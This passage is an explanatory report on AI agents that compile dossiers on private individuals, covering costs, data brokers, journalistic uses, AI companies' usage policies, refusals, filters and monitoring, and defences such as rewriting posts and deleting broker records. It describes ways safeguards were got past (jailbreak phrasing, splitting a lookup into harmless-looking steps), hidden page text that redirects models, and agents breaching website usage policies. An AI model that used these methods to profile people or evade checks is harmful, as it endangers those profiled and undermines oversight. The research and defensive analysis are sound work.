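To test how the agent would cope with someone who resisted, the researchers worked with one volunteer to plant false information online, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements and a changed birth year, home town and internship dates. In the dossier, the agent reported that the volunteer was engaged in deliberate, light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking her used just 5 percent more of the agent's budget. The test was very small, with only one person, and the false details were mild enough to be easily undone. Still, the result suggests that a few false details will not protect someone whose true details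 are still online.

### What a lower price changes

Paleka and colleagues argue that online privacy always depended on cost, because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". This is the idea of practical obscurity with prices added, so we can ask whom the old price of an investigation protected.

The old price of $284 did not protect the victims of large frauds, because a criminal who hopes to empty a savings account could already afford it. The new price of $16 is still too high to justify investigating everyone who might receive a phishing email. On the assumptions that Heiding and colleagues used, an automated email brings in between $0.41 and $5.85 per recipient, so a $16 lookup would lose money. The four-cent profiles in their trial were good enough for phishing.

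The people newly at risk are those whom somebody would pay $16, but not $284, to investigate. A jealous former partner might pay $16, as might a neighbour in a dispute over a fence. An employer would pay $320 to investigate a shortlist of 20 applicants, compared with $5,680 before.

The difference also grows with the number of targets. Looking up 10,000 people at four hours each would take 20 investigators about a year and cost $2.8 million. The agent would cost $160,000 at the smaller budget, and many copies could run at once. The researchers' own dossiers cost about $100 each, or roughly $14,000 for the whole group.

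Hiring an investigator also means telling another person what you want. The investigator can ask why a client needs a woman's address, turn the job down or later give evidence about it. Someone who runs an agent on an open-weight model doesn't have to explain the request to anyone. The comparison did not measure the protection that an investigator's involvement can provide, which is separate from the price.

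The study measured what an investigation costs, not how many people want one. The harassment forum is evidence that some people do, but none of this shows that more people are being investigated.

### Whether the facts were already public

The main argument against calling this a new harm is that the agent revealed only what was already available. On this view, a person who objects to a dossier is really objecting to the pages it cites, and should ask for those pages to be removed.

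A small experiment at the University of California, San Diego, offers some support. In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues built an agent that starts with only a name and writes a profile with a source for each claim. (OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is investigation using public material.) They tried it on members of their own team and concluded that the main risk was how little it takes to gather scattered public facts, "not the discovery of secret information". The Supreme Court also considered gathering public facts a risk in 1989.

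Their experiment was almost bound to reach that conclusion about secrets, because they limited the agent to the team's own public profiles and similar pages and ruled out inferring anything sensitive. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built had no such limits, and much of what surprised its subjects was not public in the ordinary sense. Unlike a professor's office number that a university posts on its website, a customer record in a leaked database is available only because somebody stole it. The affair may not have been written down anywhere, since the agent could infer it from two sets of dates.

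Asking for pages to be taken down would have done little in the last two cases. The owner of a leaked record cannot recall every copy, and the participant with the overlapping relationships would have had to guess which harmless dates an agent might compare. The objection is sound for facts that people or their employers chose to publish. How much of a typical dossier it covers depends on how many findings came from leaks and inference.

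### What brokers already sell

A related argument is that anyone with money could already buy such information. Apps often contain code from other companies, and some of it collects the phone's location. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) describes how companies have sold this data to people who want to follow someone. In 2019, New York Times writers examined location data from more than 12 million phones and easily traced a Washington Post journalist. An agent that searches web pages can't match a record of where a phone has been, so data brokers were ahead of agents for this kind of surveillance.

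The investigators could use paid databases, yet they answered only 55 percent of the questions in four hours. If data brokers' files had contained most of the answers, that would have been enough time to find them. The agent could search commercial databases too, so it probably did better because it did more with the records after buying them, such as checking which of several people a record describes and following up a name in it. A more direct test of whether the files contain the answers would be to buy a ready-made profile of each of the seven volunteers and score it on the same 88 questions.

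Brokers and agents also make each other more effective, because a broker's file is more useful to a buyer who has an agent to study it. The existing trade is therefore a reason to worry more about agents, but restricting brokers would also make agents less effective.

### Journalists and other legitimate investigators

People with good reasons to investigate others also lack time. BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations team, used agents to study nationalist vigilante groups in Russia, where restrictions on journalism make reporting difficult. The team explains in the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* that its system, Haystack, collected 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups. Haystack then made 55,000 assessments of the posts, such as whether a post mentioned a raid on migrants.

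The results suggested that one group, Russkaya Obshina, had the largest presence on the ground. It organized street patrols and raids on workplaces, shops, nightclubs and hostels. Sorting the posts by hand would have taken weeks or months. The agents also flagged coded insults for migrant workers, which reporters who did not speak Russian could then check with colleagues who did.

The team decided against letting the agents plan and carry out whole investigations from a single instruction, because agents were less likely to guess or stray from the task when a reporter gave directions at each stage. Journalists also checked the leads by hand. This was slower than the nearly unsupervised work of the dossier agent, but it dealt with the few false claims hidden among true ones. Unlike a suspicious neighbour, a reporter has a professional reason to check claims before publishing them.

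Haystack is strong evidence that agents can help with investigations in the public interest, but weaker evidence that journalists need agents that write dossiers on private individuals, because the BBC team studied what organized groups said and did in public. A ban on profiling private people could have allowed all of that work. However, the team designed the system for any kind of investigation and is considering adding public records and documents.

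Other legitimate uses do involve a named person. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) tests an agent that compiles dossiers on scholars and the practical effects of their research. The agent searches five research databases and the web, and a separate step looks for gaps, contradictions and weak sources. According to the paper, choosing the wrong profile page at the start will spoil every later item, from publications to grants. A reviewer can prevent this by quickly confirming a few pages, a check that would suit most honest uses of lookup.

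Someone checking a future business partner may need to know about past bankruptcies, court cases and other companies, but usually not the partner's romantic history. A limit on the kinds of fact agents can look up would be hard to set, because the same fact can be relevant in one case and intrusive in another. The participant's family tie to a senior officer would matter to a reporter if the participant sold equipment to the army, but would be a private matter if the participant taught piano.

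After reading what the agent had found about them, 42 percent of participants thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14 percent thought that assistants should usually help. The remaining 44 percent chose neither.

### Governments

Paleka and colleagues' largest claim is that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". The experiments support part of this claim. An agency that could afford to investigate 500 critics at $284 each could investigate nearly 9,000 for the same money at $16 each, and the agent's ability to link anonymous accounts to names would matter most to people who criticize a government under a pseudonym. But the study had no government users, and it did not examine whether people say less when they expect to be investigated.

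Many governments also have sources that the agent lacked, such as tax files and phone records, so cheap searches of the open web may add less to their power at home. The searches could add more when a government wants to find exiles in a country whose records it cannot demand. A system like Haystack would need little change to do this. BBC Eye's agents looked for nationalist language and mentions of raids, and a security service could have similar agents look for criticism of the president.

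There is little evidence of how intelligence agencies use AI now. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that they appear to use it to collect and interpret large amounts of public and private data, and that it can probably map relationships and identify targets. Privacy International also found that this happens almost entirely in secret, so the report has to use words like "appear" and "likely".

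Police purchases are sometimes easier to trace. For *This College Protester Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, 404 Media used a public records request to obtain a presentation that the company Massive Blue had given to the Texas Department of Public Safety. Massive Blue was offering police AI-run online characters that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. As of the summer before the article, the product had not led to any known arrests. The presentation is evidence that companies want to sell police departments AI agents that pose as people, but it does not show that the agents work.

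## What AI companies do to prevent misuse, and how well it works

Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has to accept a usage policy that lists what the company forbids. Because people can ignore the policy, companies also train their models to refuse some requests, block others with filters, require agents to get approval before acting, and close the accounts of people they catch breaking the rules. Independent evidence of how well this works is limited and mixed. In 2026, one team found that commercial assistants often refused to write a profile of a named person, while another found that ChatGPT answered most of a set of questions about how to carry out surveillance.

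### From approving products to monitoring accounts

Until October 2022, programmers who built a product on OpenAI's models needed the company's approval, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). On November 9 of that year, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their products and began looking for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. Monitoring can cover far more customers than advance approval, which requires somebody to examine every product. But it usually detects misuse only after it has begun, whereas advance approval can stop a stalking tool before anyone uses it.

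OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) required products that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "parody", unless the person was a historical public figure. Google published its first generative AI policy on March 14, 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features* (2023). An early version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* banned generating personally identifying information "for distribution or other harm" and impersonating anyone, living or dead, to deceive. An early Anthropic policy banned phishing, social engineering and the inappropriate use of personal information.

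Google later simplified its wording without adding any prohibitions, according to its post *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic added rules after releasing its own agents. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) warned that agents created a potential for "scaled abuse" and announced a new section on breaking into computers and networks. Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks changes to such documents. OpenAI's current policy followed eight days later.

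### What the current rules forbid

Anthropic's main rule on looking people up depends on the user's purpose. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts, or to compile dossiers on individuals, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". A woman may therefore use Claude to check a future business partner, but the same search would break the rules if she meant to frighten him. Other parts of the policy apply even when the user means no harm. For example, customers may not collect non-public contact details without permission, or track somebody's movements or online activities without consent.

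OpenAI forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Google's current *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits tracking people without their consent. It also prohibits using personal data without "legally-required consent", so the same lookup could violate the policy in one country but not in another.

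OpenAI bans using a person's voice or photorealistic image without consent in ways that could make people think it is genuine. Anthropic bans impersonating real people to mislead others, but allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Anthropic also requires any consumer chatbot or agent that communicates with outsiders to disclose that it is an AI. Under such a rule, the keyboard buyer in Toronto would have known he was dealing with software, but he still wouldn't have known that its message about being home was false.

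Under Anthropic's policy, employers who use Claude to rank job applicants and landlords who use it to approve tenants must have a qualified person review the recommendation and must tell the applicant that AI was involved. The requirement does not cover research and summaries that stop short of a recommendation. For example, a landlord who asked for a summary of an applicant's past and then made the decision himself would not have to tell the applicant anything under this rule.

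Both companies also have separate rules for government agencies. OpenAI requires police and intelligence agencies to get its approval first. Anthropic prohibits using its models to monitor people in police investigations, but may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

Anthropic holds customers responsible for everything their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Under such a rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have been responsible for the attack on Scott Shambaugh even if nobody had ordered it. But assigning responsibility afterwards does little for the victim if the company cannot identify the operator.

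### How OpenAI wants its models to answer

Besides setting usage policies for customers, developers use refusal training to influence the model's behavior. They give the model many sample requests and adjust it to make the responses they prefer more likely. This produces a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule, which helps explain why milder wording got past refusals in the KAIST experiments of 2024.

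OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to respond, prohibits them from providing private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". The rule therefore gives some protection to information that is public but hard to find. Neither a customer's product nor a user's instructions can override the rule, because it has the highest level of authority in the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to it up to August 2026.

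In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks how to reach the mayor of Toronto, the model should give the office phone number and email address rather than refuse. If the user then asks for her personal cell phone number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. If a user asks for real estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should list them with their contact details, because agents advertise these to get customers.

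In a harder example, a user wants to propose a partnership to a company called Acme and asks for every employee's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. OpenAI wants the model to withhold the private details but suggest another way to approach the company. It treats a flat refusal as a mistake, along with a plan to collect names from professional networking sites and guess the email addresses.

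These distinctions protect home addresses better than they prevent impersonation. A stalker may need a home address, but someone trying to deceive a school accountant can start with her work email and the head teacher's name, which the school may publish for good reasons. An assistant could supply both without breaking the privacy rule.

The *Model Spec* also contains an exception for material the user already has. For example, the model should convert an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user gains little, since ordinary software could do the same, and tells the model to assume the user has the right to use the file. The model may not add missing details or fetch restricted material from a link. Someone with a leaked customer list could still use the exception to have the model sort it.

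Since September 2025, OpenAI has favoured "safe completion" over refusal. The model withholds the dangerous part of an answer, explains the limit and helps with the rest. This suits requests to look up a person, because a single request often asks for both acceptable and unacceptable details. It also makes refusals harder to count, because an answer that begins with an apology may still contain something harmful.

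### Filters, tools and confirmations

A filter is separate software that checks a request before the model answers, or an answer before the user sees it. It can catch a request that the model would have accepted. Anthropic warns users that its filters may block some outputs, and that a block does not by itself mean a user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* help index describes additional checks that may delay or withhold answers to biological and cybersecurity requests.

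Personal data is hard to filter. Software can easily recognize a phone number in an answer, but a florist's number looks the same as a private person's. To tell them apart, the filter would need to know whose number it is and where it came from. OpenAI asks its models to cite sources for personal data where possible, which would give a filter or a careful user something to check.

Companies can also limit the tools they run themselves, for example by blocking certain pages or stopping an agent after a certain number of searches.

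Tools can also endanger the agent's own user. A web page may contain instructions for AI systems, such as to send the user's private information to the page's owner. An agent with access to the user's inbox could leak its contents if it obeyed them. The *Model Spec* therefore tells models not to trust random web pages at all, and to ignore any instructions in them that the user would not have wanted followed. This defence again depends on training.

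Confirmation is more dependable when the program enforces it, because the agent then cannot send a message until somebody presses a button. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents to the *Model Spec*, according to its release notes. An agent should act only within limits the user has agreed to, and it should avoid irreversible actions where it can and disclose them. Giving a stranger someone's home address is irreversible because the stranger cannot be made to forget it.

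But a confirmation protects people only from actions the user did not intend. It might have prevented the stranger's visit to Matt Robb's building, and perhaps the attack on Shambaugh. It won't stop a harasser who has asked an agent to write to his victim in her sister's name, because he will approve the message.

### Monitoring and bans

A company that monitors accounts can see a pattern that no single request reveals. According to the help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google combines automated systems with human review to look for privacy violations, scams and attempts to get around its protections. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow down or limit the account, or close it. OpenAI lets customers appeal its enforcement decisions.

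Monitoring has exposed at least one operation that resembles looking people up on a large scale. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China whose users had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests, write sales pitches for the tool, and translate protest announcements. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, points out that OpenAI disclosed little about whether its content filters helped find the accounts.

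Banned users can also return under another name. Anthropic forbids this, along with spreading one operation over several accounts, but it has to recognize the person to enforce either rule. Monitoring reduces privacy because software and sometimes employees examine what customers write. A woman who asks an assistant how to hide her address from a violent former partner may mention many of the same details as the man looking for her, so monitoring could flag her conversation too.

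### ChatGPT and 110 questions about surveillance

Hussain tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 110 requests related to surveillance, using the public website without logging in. Half the requests were plain questions and half used known tricks for getting around refusals. She read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantial help.

ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60 percent) and 40 of the 55 that used a trick (73 percent). The table combines both kinds of request. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

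| Subject of the request | Answers that gave substantial help |
|---|---|
| Combinations of several surveillance methods | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Cameras, sensors and other equipment | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Profiling, locating or unmasking individuals | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Inferring private characteristics | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Writing surveillance software | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Automated monitoring systems | 8 of 15 (53%) |
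| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The third row is the closest to looking someone up. In one answer, ChatGPT explained how an investigator could use a person's name and city to work out where they probably lived. It described a method but did not search for anyone. Hussain did not test agents with tools, leaving that for later research, so her results do not show how often ChatGPT would give out a real person's address.

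This also explains how a model that usually protects personal data could produce her results. The *Model Spec* has one rule on private information and another on illegal activity, and a general explanation of how investigators work may break neither. Some answers are harder to excuse. OpenAI does not want its models to give actionable help with illicit activities, but ChatGPT gave technical specifications for a network of hidden microphones in an apartment building.

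Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT, and she states that rates from any fixed set of requests describe only that set. The 60 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance requests in general. An honest engineer might also make some of the requests, such as asking how to process images from 500 cameras at once. Hussain was the only person who labelled the answers, although labels from two language models matched hers between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time.

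The study also does not show how much the tricks helped, because the plain requests and the disguised ones covered different situations. Hussain retried the 22 plain requests that had failed, adding a standard opening phrase meant to weaken refusals, and 8 succeeded. But a model may answer differently each time, and she did not retry the requests without the phrase, so some of the 8 might have succeeded anyway.

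She found four answers in which ChatGPT declined the request but included working code for a narrower version that could still do harm. Two standard programs for scoring harmful answers rated all four as harmless overall. A company that relied on such scores would count these answers as successes for its safeguards.

Hussain accepts that much of the information was already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT adds something by combining it, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. The earlier argument about practical obscurity applies here to knowledge of methods instead of facts about a person. Hussain did not measure how much ChatGPT adds over an ordinary web search.

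### A profile that the assistants would not write

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues, the San Diego team that built a profile-writing agent, also tested commercial assistants, including Claude and ChatGPT's deep research feature. They asked for a profile of a named person, with sources, and explained that the person had consented. The assistants often refused, but the team published no refusal rate, so "often" could mean a small majority of the time or nearly every time.

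The team's own agent, which ran on models from the Qwen family, wrote the profiles the assistants would not write. It profiled ten people who had agreed to take part. 81 percent of its claims were correct, and it found 73 percent of the verifiable facts. A person doing the same work by hand got 95 percent of claims right and found 93 percent of the facts, but took 4.2 hours, compared with 1.5 for the agent.

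Lin and colleagues rightly conclude that an assistant's refusal doesn't mean it is unable to do the task. Each refusal in the test also blocked a legitimate request, because everyone involved had consented. But the assistants had no way to confirm the consent, and if they had accepted the explanation, a stalker could have used the same one.

Refusals also differ greatly between companies. When Futurism's journalists asked Grok for private people's home addresses in December 2025, it almost never refused. One company's safeguards cannot prevent misuse of another company's assistant, and users can choose which assistant to ask. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) describes the public as largely dependent on developers to protect privacy voluntarily.

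Better tests would give assistants with web search several versions of each request, some innocent and some with signs of bad intent, and count the private details they revealed and the legitimate requests they refused. Researchers who attempt this may need permission. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits bypassing its safeguards without authorization. These rules deter people who would claim to be researchers if caught, but they also let companies decide who checks their work. Hussain calls for regular independent audits. She also asks companies to disclose which model the public is using, information the ChatGPT website did not give her.

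### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

"Where does Anna Keller work now?" could come from an old friend, a debt collector or a man she has moved away to avoid. The *Model Spec* tells models to assume good intentions when the purpose is unclear, unless another rule forbids the answer. It also tells them never to ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would mostly inconvenience honest people, because a stalker can invent a good reason.

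OpenAI avoids some of this problem by judging the kind of information requested instead of the person asking. If a model never gives out a private individual's home address, it doesn't have to identify which users are stalkers. But this only protects facts that are always treated as private. Anna Keller's employer may be listed on her public profile, and if she has fled from someone, revealing where she works may be as dangerous as revealing her address.

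Filters that try to detect bad intent can also flag far more legitimate requests than harmful ones, because most people who look somebody up mean no harm. Suppose 100 of 100,000 lookup requests are made with bad intent. A filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 90 harmful requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. If the company blocked every flagged request, more than 98 percent of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

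The same filter is more useful if a flag leads to a closer look at the account instead of an immediate refusal. Forty searches in a week for the same woman's car, gym and new address are much stronger evidence of misuse than one search for a former colleague. The company still has to examine many innocent people's searches, and the review comes too late if the first answer gave the user enough to do harm.

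### Harmful tasks made of harmless steps

In the interview study, Li got past a model's safeguards by dividing the work into steps that each looked like ordinary research. An agent may do the same without intending to deceive, because agents work by dividing tasks into steps. Finding a staff page, reading a wedding announcement and checking a running club's results are each harmless, but together they can show where someone will be alone on Sunday morning.

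Hussain's table may show the same weakness. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several methods, and she concludes that it failed to recognize the added risk of combining them. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 12 such requests and they also differed from the others in other ways.

A safeguard can check the collected material as a whole instead of checking each step separately. The program that runs an agent keeps every earlier result, so a filter could check the record as it grows and the final report before the user receives it. The final report is plainly a dossier, even if each search looked innocent. The filter still could not distinguish a journalist from a stalker, but it could withhold details such as the person's home address and Sunday routine from either user.

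This works only when one company's assistant handles the whole task. A user can gather facts with one company's assistant, paste them into another's and ask for a friendly letter. The second model receives nothing that shows how the user got the facts, and the *Model Spec* allows it to summarize or rewrite material the user already has. MJ Rathbun's operator also used several providers. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts, as banks do about fraud, but some of it would be about customers who had done nothing wrong.

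### Models that nobody supervises

None of these measures applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, as the Braunschweig researchers did. A developer may train such a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply.

Refusals by commercial assistants can still restore some of the effort that agents removed, though they cannot make lookup impossible. A jealous former partner whom ChatGPT refuses to help has to find another model, connect it to search tools and check its output for mistakes. Many people will not bother, just as few would once have travelled to a courthouse to look up someone's records.

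The harassment forum shows how that protection can fail, because one skilled developer can do the work for everyone else. Refusals therefore deter individuals acting alone better than they deter groups that share tools.

People who use open-weight models may also rely on other companies to run them. Lin and colleagues rented access to their main models through a company called OpenRouter, which could in principle have refused the requests. Any agent that looks people up also has to get its information from outside sources, so search companies, websites and data brokers can limit what it retrieves, whichever model it uses.

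### The cost of refusing

Many people have good reasons to look someone up, such as a tenant checking whether a landlord owns the flat, a reporter trying to reach a witness, or a person who wants to know what strangers can find out about them. Strict refusal would be simple to enforce but would fail these people, so OpenAI treats needless refusals as errors. However, it makes no exception for a good cause when the information is private, so its models should refuse to give out a witness's home address, even to a reporter who needs it.

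In easier cases, a partial answer is enough. The model can confirm that a landlord's company exists without giving his home address, or suggest contacting a witness through an employer or lawyer. The user often gets what they need, and the other person can decide whether to reply. An assistant could also pass on a message without revealing the recipient's address, although a stalker could exploit that too.

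Searching for information about oneself seems the most clearly legitimate case, but an assistant usually cannot tell who is typing. For the same reason, OpenAI's models are not supposed to tailor a political argument to a user who asks to be persuaded, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A company could verify users' identities before showing them their own profiles, but users would then have to give the company an identity document.

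Anthropic could also let reporters and licensed investigators apply for verification, which would allow it to refuse more requests from everyone else. It already lets some users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it exempts journalism from parts of its surveillance rules as long as the work does not serve a prohibited purpose. But to verify reporters, it would have to decide who counts as a journalist. Freelancers and reporters working under hostile governments would find it hardest to qualify, and they may face the greatest risk if they identify themselves.

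## Limiting what can be found, and the law on lookup and impersonation

People can limit what any agent finds about them, whichever model it uses, by rewriting their posts, adding misleading text to their own web pages or having data brokers delete their records. These measures cannot remove what relatives, employers and public registers have published. The law covers some of this remaining exposure, but mainly when somebody publishes a dossier or impersonates someone. It offers much less protection against a private individual who compiles a dossier without publishing it.

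### Rewriting posts to remove facts

Someone with a pseudonymous account can ask a language model to rewrite each post before publishing it. "My lab in Ghent has finished the third year of its eel survey" might become "a long project at work has reached a milestone". Masking software would delete only "Ghent", so an agent could still search for the eel survey.

Besides masking, Wen and Li tried several stronger methods on the same 143 artificial interviews, with 12 model set-ups as attackers. The rates start high because at least one set-up had already identified each person.

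| Change to the interview | Average share of people identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking of names and places | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrase by a model | 45.9% |
| Deletion of passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks | 35.1% |
| Replacement of identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

False facts worked best on average, although they changed less than 1 percent of the text. They stopped all 12 set-ups from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right candidate, and the most successful attacker still identified 56.6 percent of the people. False facts can also harm the writer. For example, a patient who changes their age or medication on a health forum may get the wrong advice.

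*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* measures how well rewriting an interview protects the speaker's identity and how much content is lost. The researchers took 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an agent had matched to one person or a small group, and rewrote each one in several ways. They then had three models try to identify the speaker again, and checked how much a reader could still learn about the speaker's background and views.

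| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information retained |
|---|---|---|
| Masking software | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewrites against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

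The brief instructions, which are closest to what an ordinary user would try, left between a fifth and a third of the speakers identifiable. The detailed instructions left more speakers identifiable, probably because they also told the model what to preserve.

AURA first uses a model to search the web for details that could identify the speaker, then rewrites only the passages containing those details or standard ones such as age and location. When the researchers limited it to eight standard details, the attackers identified 3 to 14 speakers, so much of the protection comes from the search for unusual clues. The rewriting worked well with open-weight models that a user could run at home, but the search still sends some clues to a search engine.

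These results describe the attackers of 2026, and the researchers do not promise protection against later models. An attacker can also read earlier posts, copies of which may survive in archives even after the writer deletes them. Someone who has spent years describing the eel survey therefore gains little by disguising the next post.

### Disguising a writing style

A post with no identifying facts may still resemble its author's other writing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that compares features such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary. They tested it on news articles with known authors, then had it report which features had revealed the writer and used that report to guide a rewrite.

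In one test, the agent had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article. It scored 0.827 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where guessing would give about 0.5. An ordinary paraphrase lowered the score to 0.762, but the guided rewrite lowered it to 0.561. In a harder test, the agent was given no suspect and had to list the three most likely authors. The right name was on the list for 15.6 percent of the original articles, 3.5 percent of the paraphrases and 1.2 percent of the guided rewrites.

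The agent relied on a prepared database with up to 500 articles per author. When it had to find candidates on the open web, it identified no one correctly in the harder test. Writing style is therefore most dangerous to people whose pursuer already suspects them and has a large sample of their writing.

An attacker can respond to rewriting by analyzing many posts together. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that nearly all methods for disguising style protect each text separately. It cites a Reddit experiment in which the true author was among the eight most likely candidates 2 percent of the time when the attacker had one comment, and 93 percent of the time with 16. Those comments had not been rewritten, so the experiment does not measure how much protection rewriting loses as posts accumulate. But if each rewritten post keeps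 some of its author's style, combining posts could make the author easier to identify in the same way.

Rewriting also takes away some of what people value in their own prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants who relied heavily on a model to write an essay found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than participants who wrote without one found theirs, though both groups were about equally satisfied. Someone hiding from a stalker may accept that loss, but it would matter more to a blogger whose readers value the voice.

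### Hidden text that misleads an agent

The owner of a web page can add text that software reads but visitors cannot see. In *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) used such text to tell language models that the contact details on the page were wrong and to supply false ones. They tried this on 100 invented profiles.

GPT-4 extracted every email address correctly when there was no protection, and none when the hidden text was added. Older tricks barely worked. Its accuracy was still 98 percent when "AT" and "DOT" replaced the symbols, and a version of the model that could read images was just as accurate when the address was a picture. However, a simple program that looks for anything shaped like an email address still found 99 percent despite the hidden text. Stopping both required combining the hidden text with a visible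 placeholder, such as "my last name" for part of the address.

Liu and colleagues also tested ways around the defense on a Google model that had extracted no email addresses from the protected pages. The most effective method, which separated the page's text more clearly from the attacker's instructions, raised the model's accuracy to 48 percent. The researchers call the gains from such methods limited, but at that rate an attacker would still get about half the addresses. They also note that an agent could read a screenshot, in which the hidden text would not appear.

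The models in these tests are now several generations old, and developers have since trained their agents to ignore instructions on web pages. That training protects the agents' own users, but it probably also weakens hidden text as a defence.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that combines misleading text with rewriting. The method disguises the details that reveal personal facts, then optimizes the text so that a model refuses to analyse it. On open-weight models, this reduced the accuracy of inferences about traits such as age and location from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. An attacker might undo some of this protection by paraphrasing the text before analysing it.

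Hidden text can also mislead honest visitors. Screen readers, which blind people use to hear a page, may read the false address aloud, and a student's AI assistant may send a question to that address. The method works only on pages the person controls, so it does nothing about information in a staff directory or a sister's wedding announcement.

### Websites that restrict automated visitors

Websites can ask automated visitors to stay away, require a login, or limit how many pages one visitor may open. An agent can ignore a request to stay away. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sometimes violated websites' explicit usage policies while collecting public data. These are individual incidents, so they don't show how often agents break such rules.

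Technical limits work better against mass collection than against a single lookup. Copying a million profiles requires a million page views, which a website can detect and block. A dossier on one person might require only three pages from each of 50 websites, and the agent would look like an ordinary visitor on each. Requiring a login stops more agents but also keeps out casual readers, archives and search engines. An attacker can still open an account, or buy the data from a broker that has already copied it.

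Keeping a page out of search results is not enough to hide it either. The dossier agent that Paleka and colleagues built searched the web and also guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites.

### Deleting records from data brokers

Commercial removal services search data brokers' files for a customer's records and request their deletion. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had 71 Americans subscribe to one of four such services, at about $14 to $17 a month. The services removed 48.2 percent of the records they found, but participants recognized only 41.1 percent of the records found as being about them.

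If a service finds 100 records, about 41 concern the customer. If it is equally successful at removing all 100, it removes 20 of the customer's records and leaves 21, and also removes about 28 that belong to other people, perhaps with the same name. These are averages for a small group made up mostly of students, but they suggest that a customer who sees 48 deletions reported may have gained much less than it seems.

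Customers also have to give the service their name, email address and city, and services that cover more brokers tend to ask for more information. Yet the tested service that covered the most brokers found the fewest records. He and colleagues examined the broker lists of ten services and found that they had only ten brokers in common, so a customer of one service could easily remain in files that another would have searched.

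California has replaced these separate requests with a single free one. The state's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* passes a resident's request to every registered broker. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), the platform opened on January 1, 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1. Jackson also mentions that reporters had found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep them out of Google's results.

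Residents enter details such as their name, phone number and email address, and can add identifiers for their phone and car. The platform converts these into scrambled codes. A broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches, so it can find the people already in its files without learning who else has signed up.

More than 550,000 Californians, between 1 and 2 percent of the state's population, had signed up by early October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. The agency reports that 99 percent of users had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. It describes these as results from the first three months, but it published them only nine weeks after processing became mandatory.

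Those figures count brokers that deleted something. They don't measure how much information remains, and a stalker needs only one file with the current address. Brokers may also keep information that a person gave them directly or that comes from public records, so an agent can still find a homeowner's address from the county's record of the purchase.

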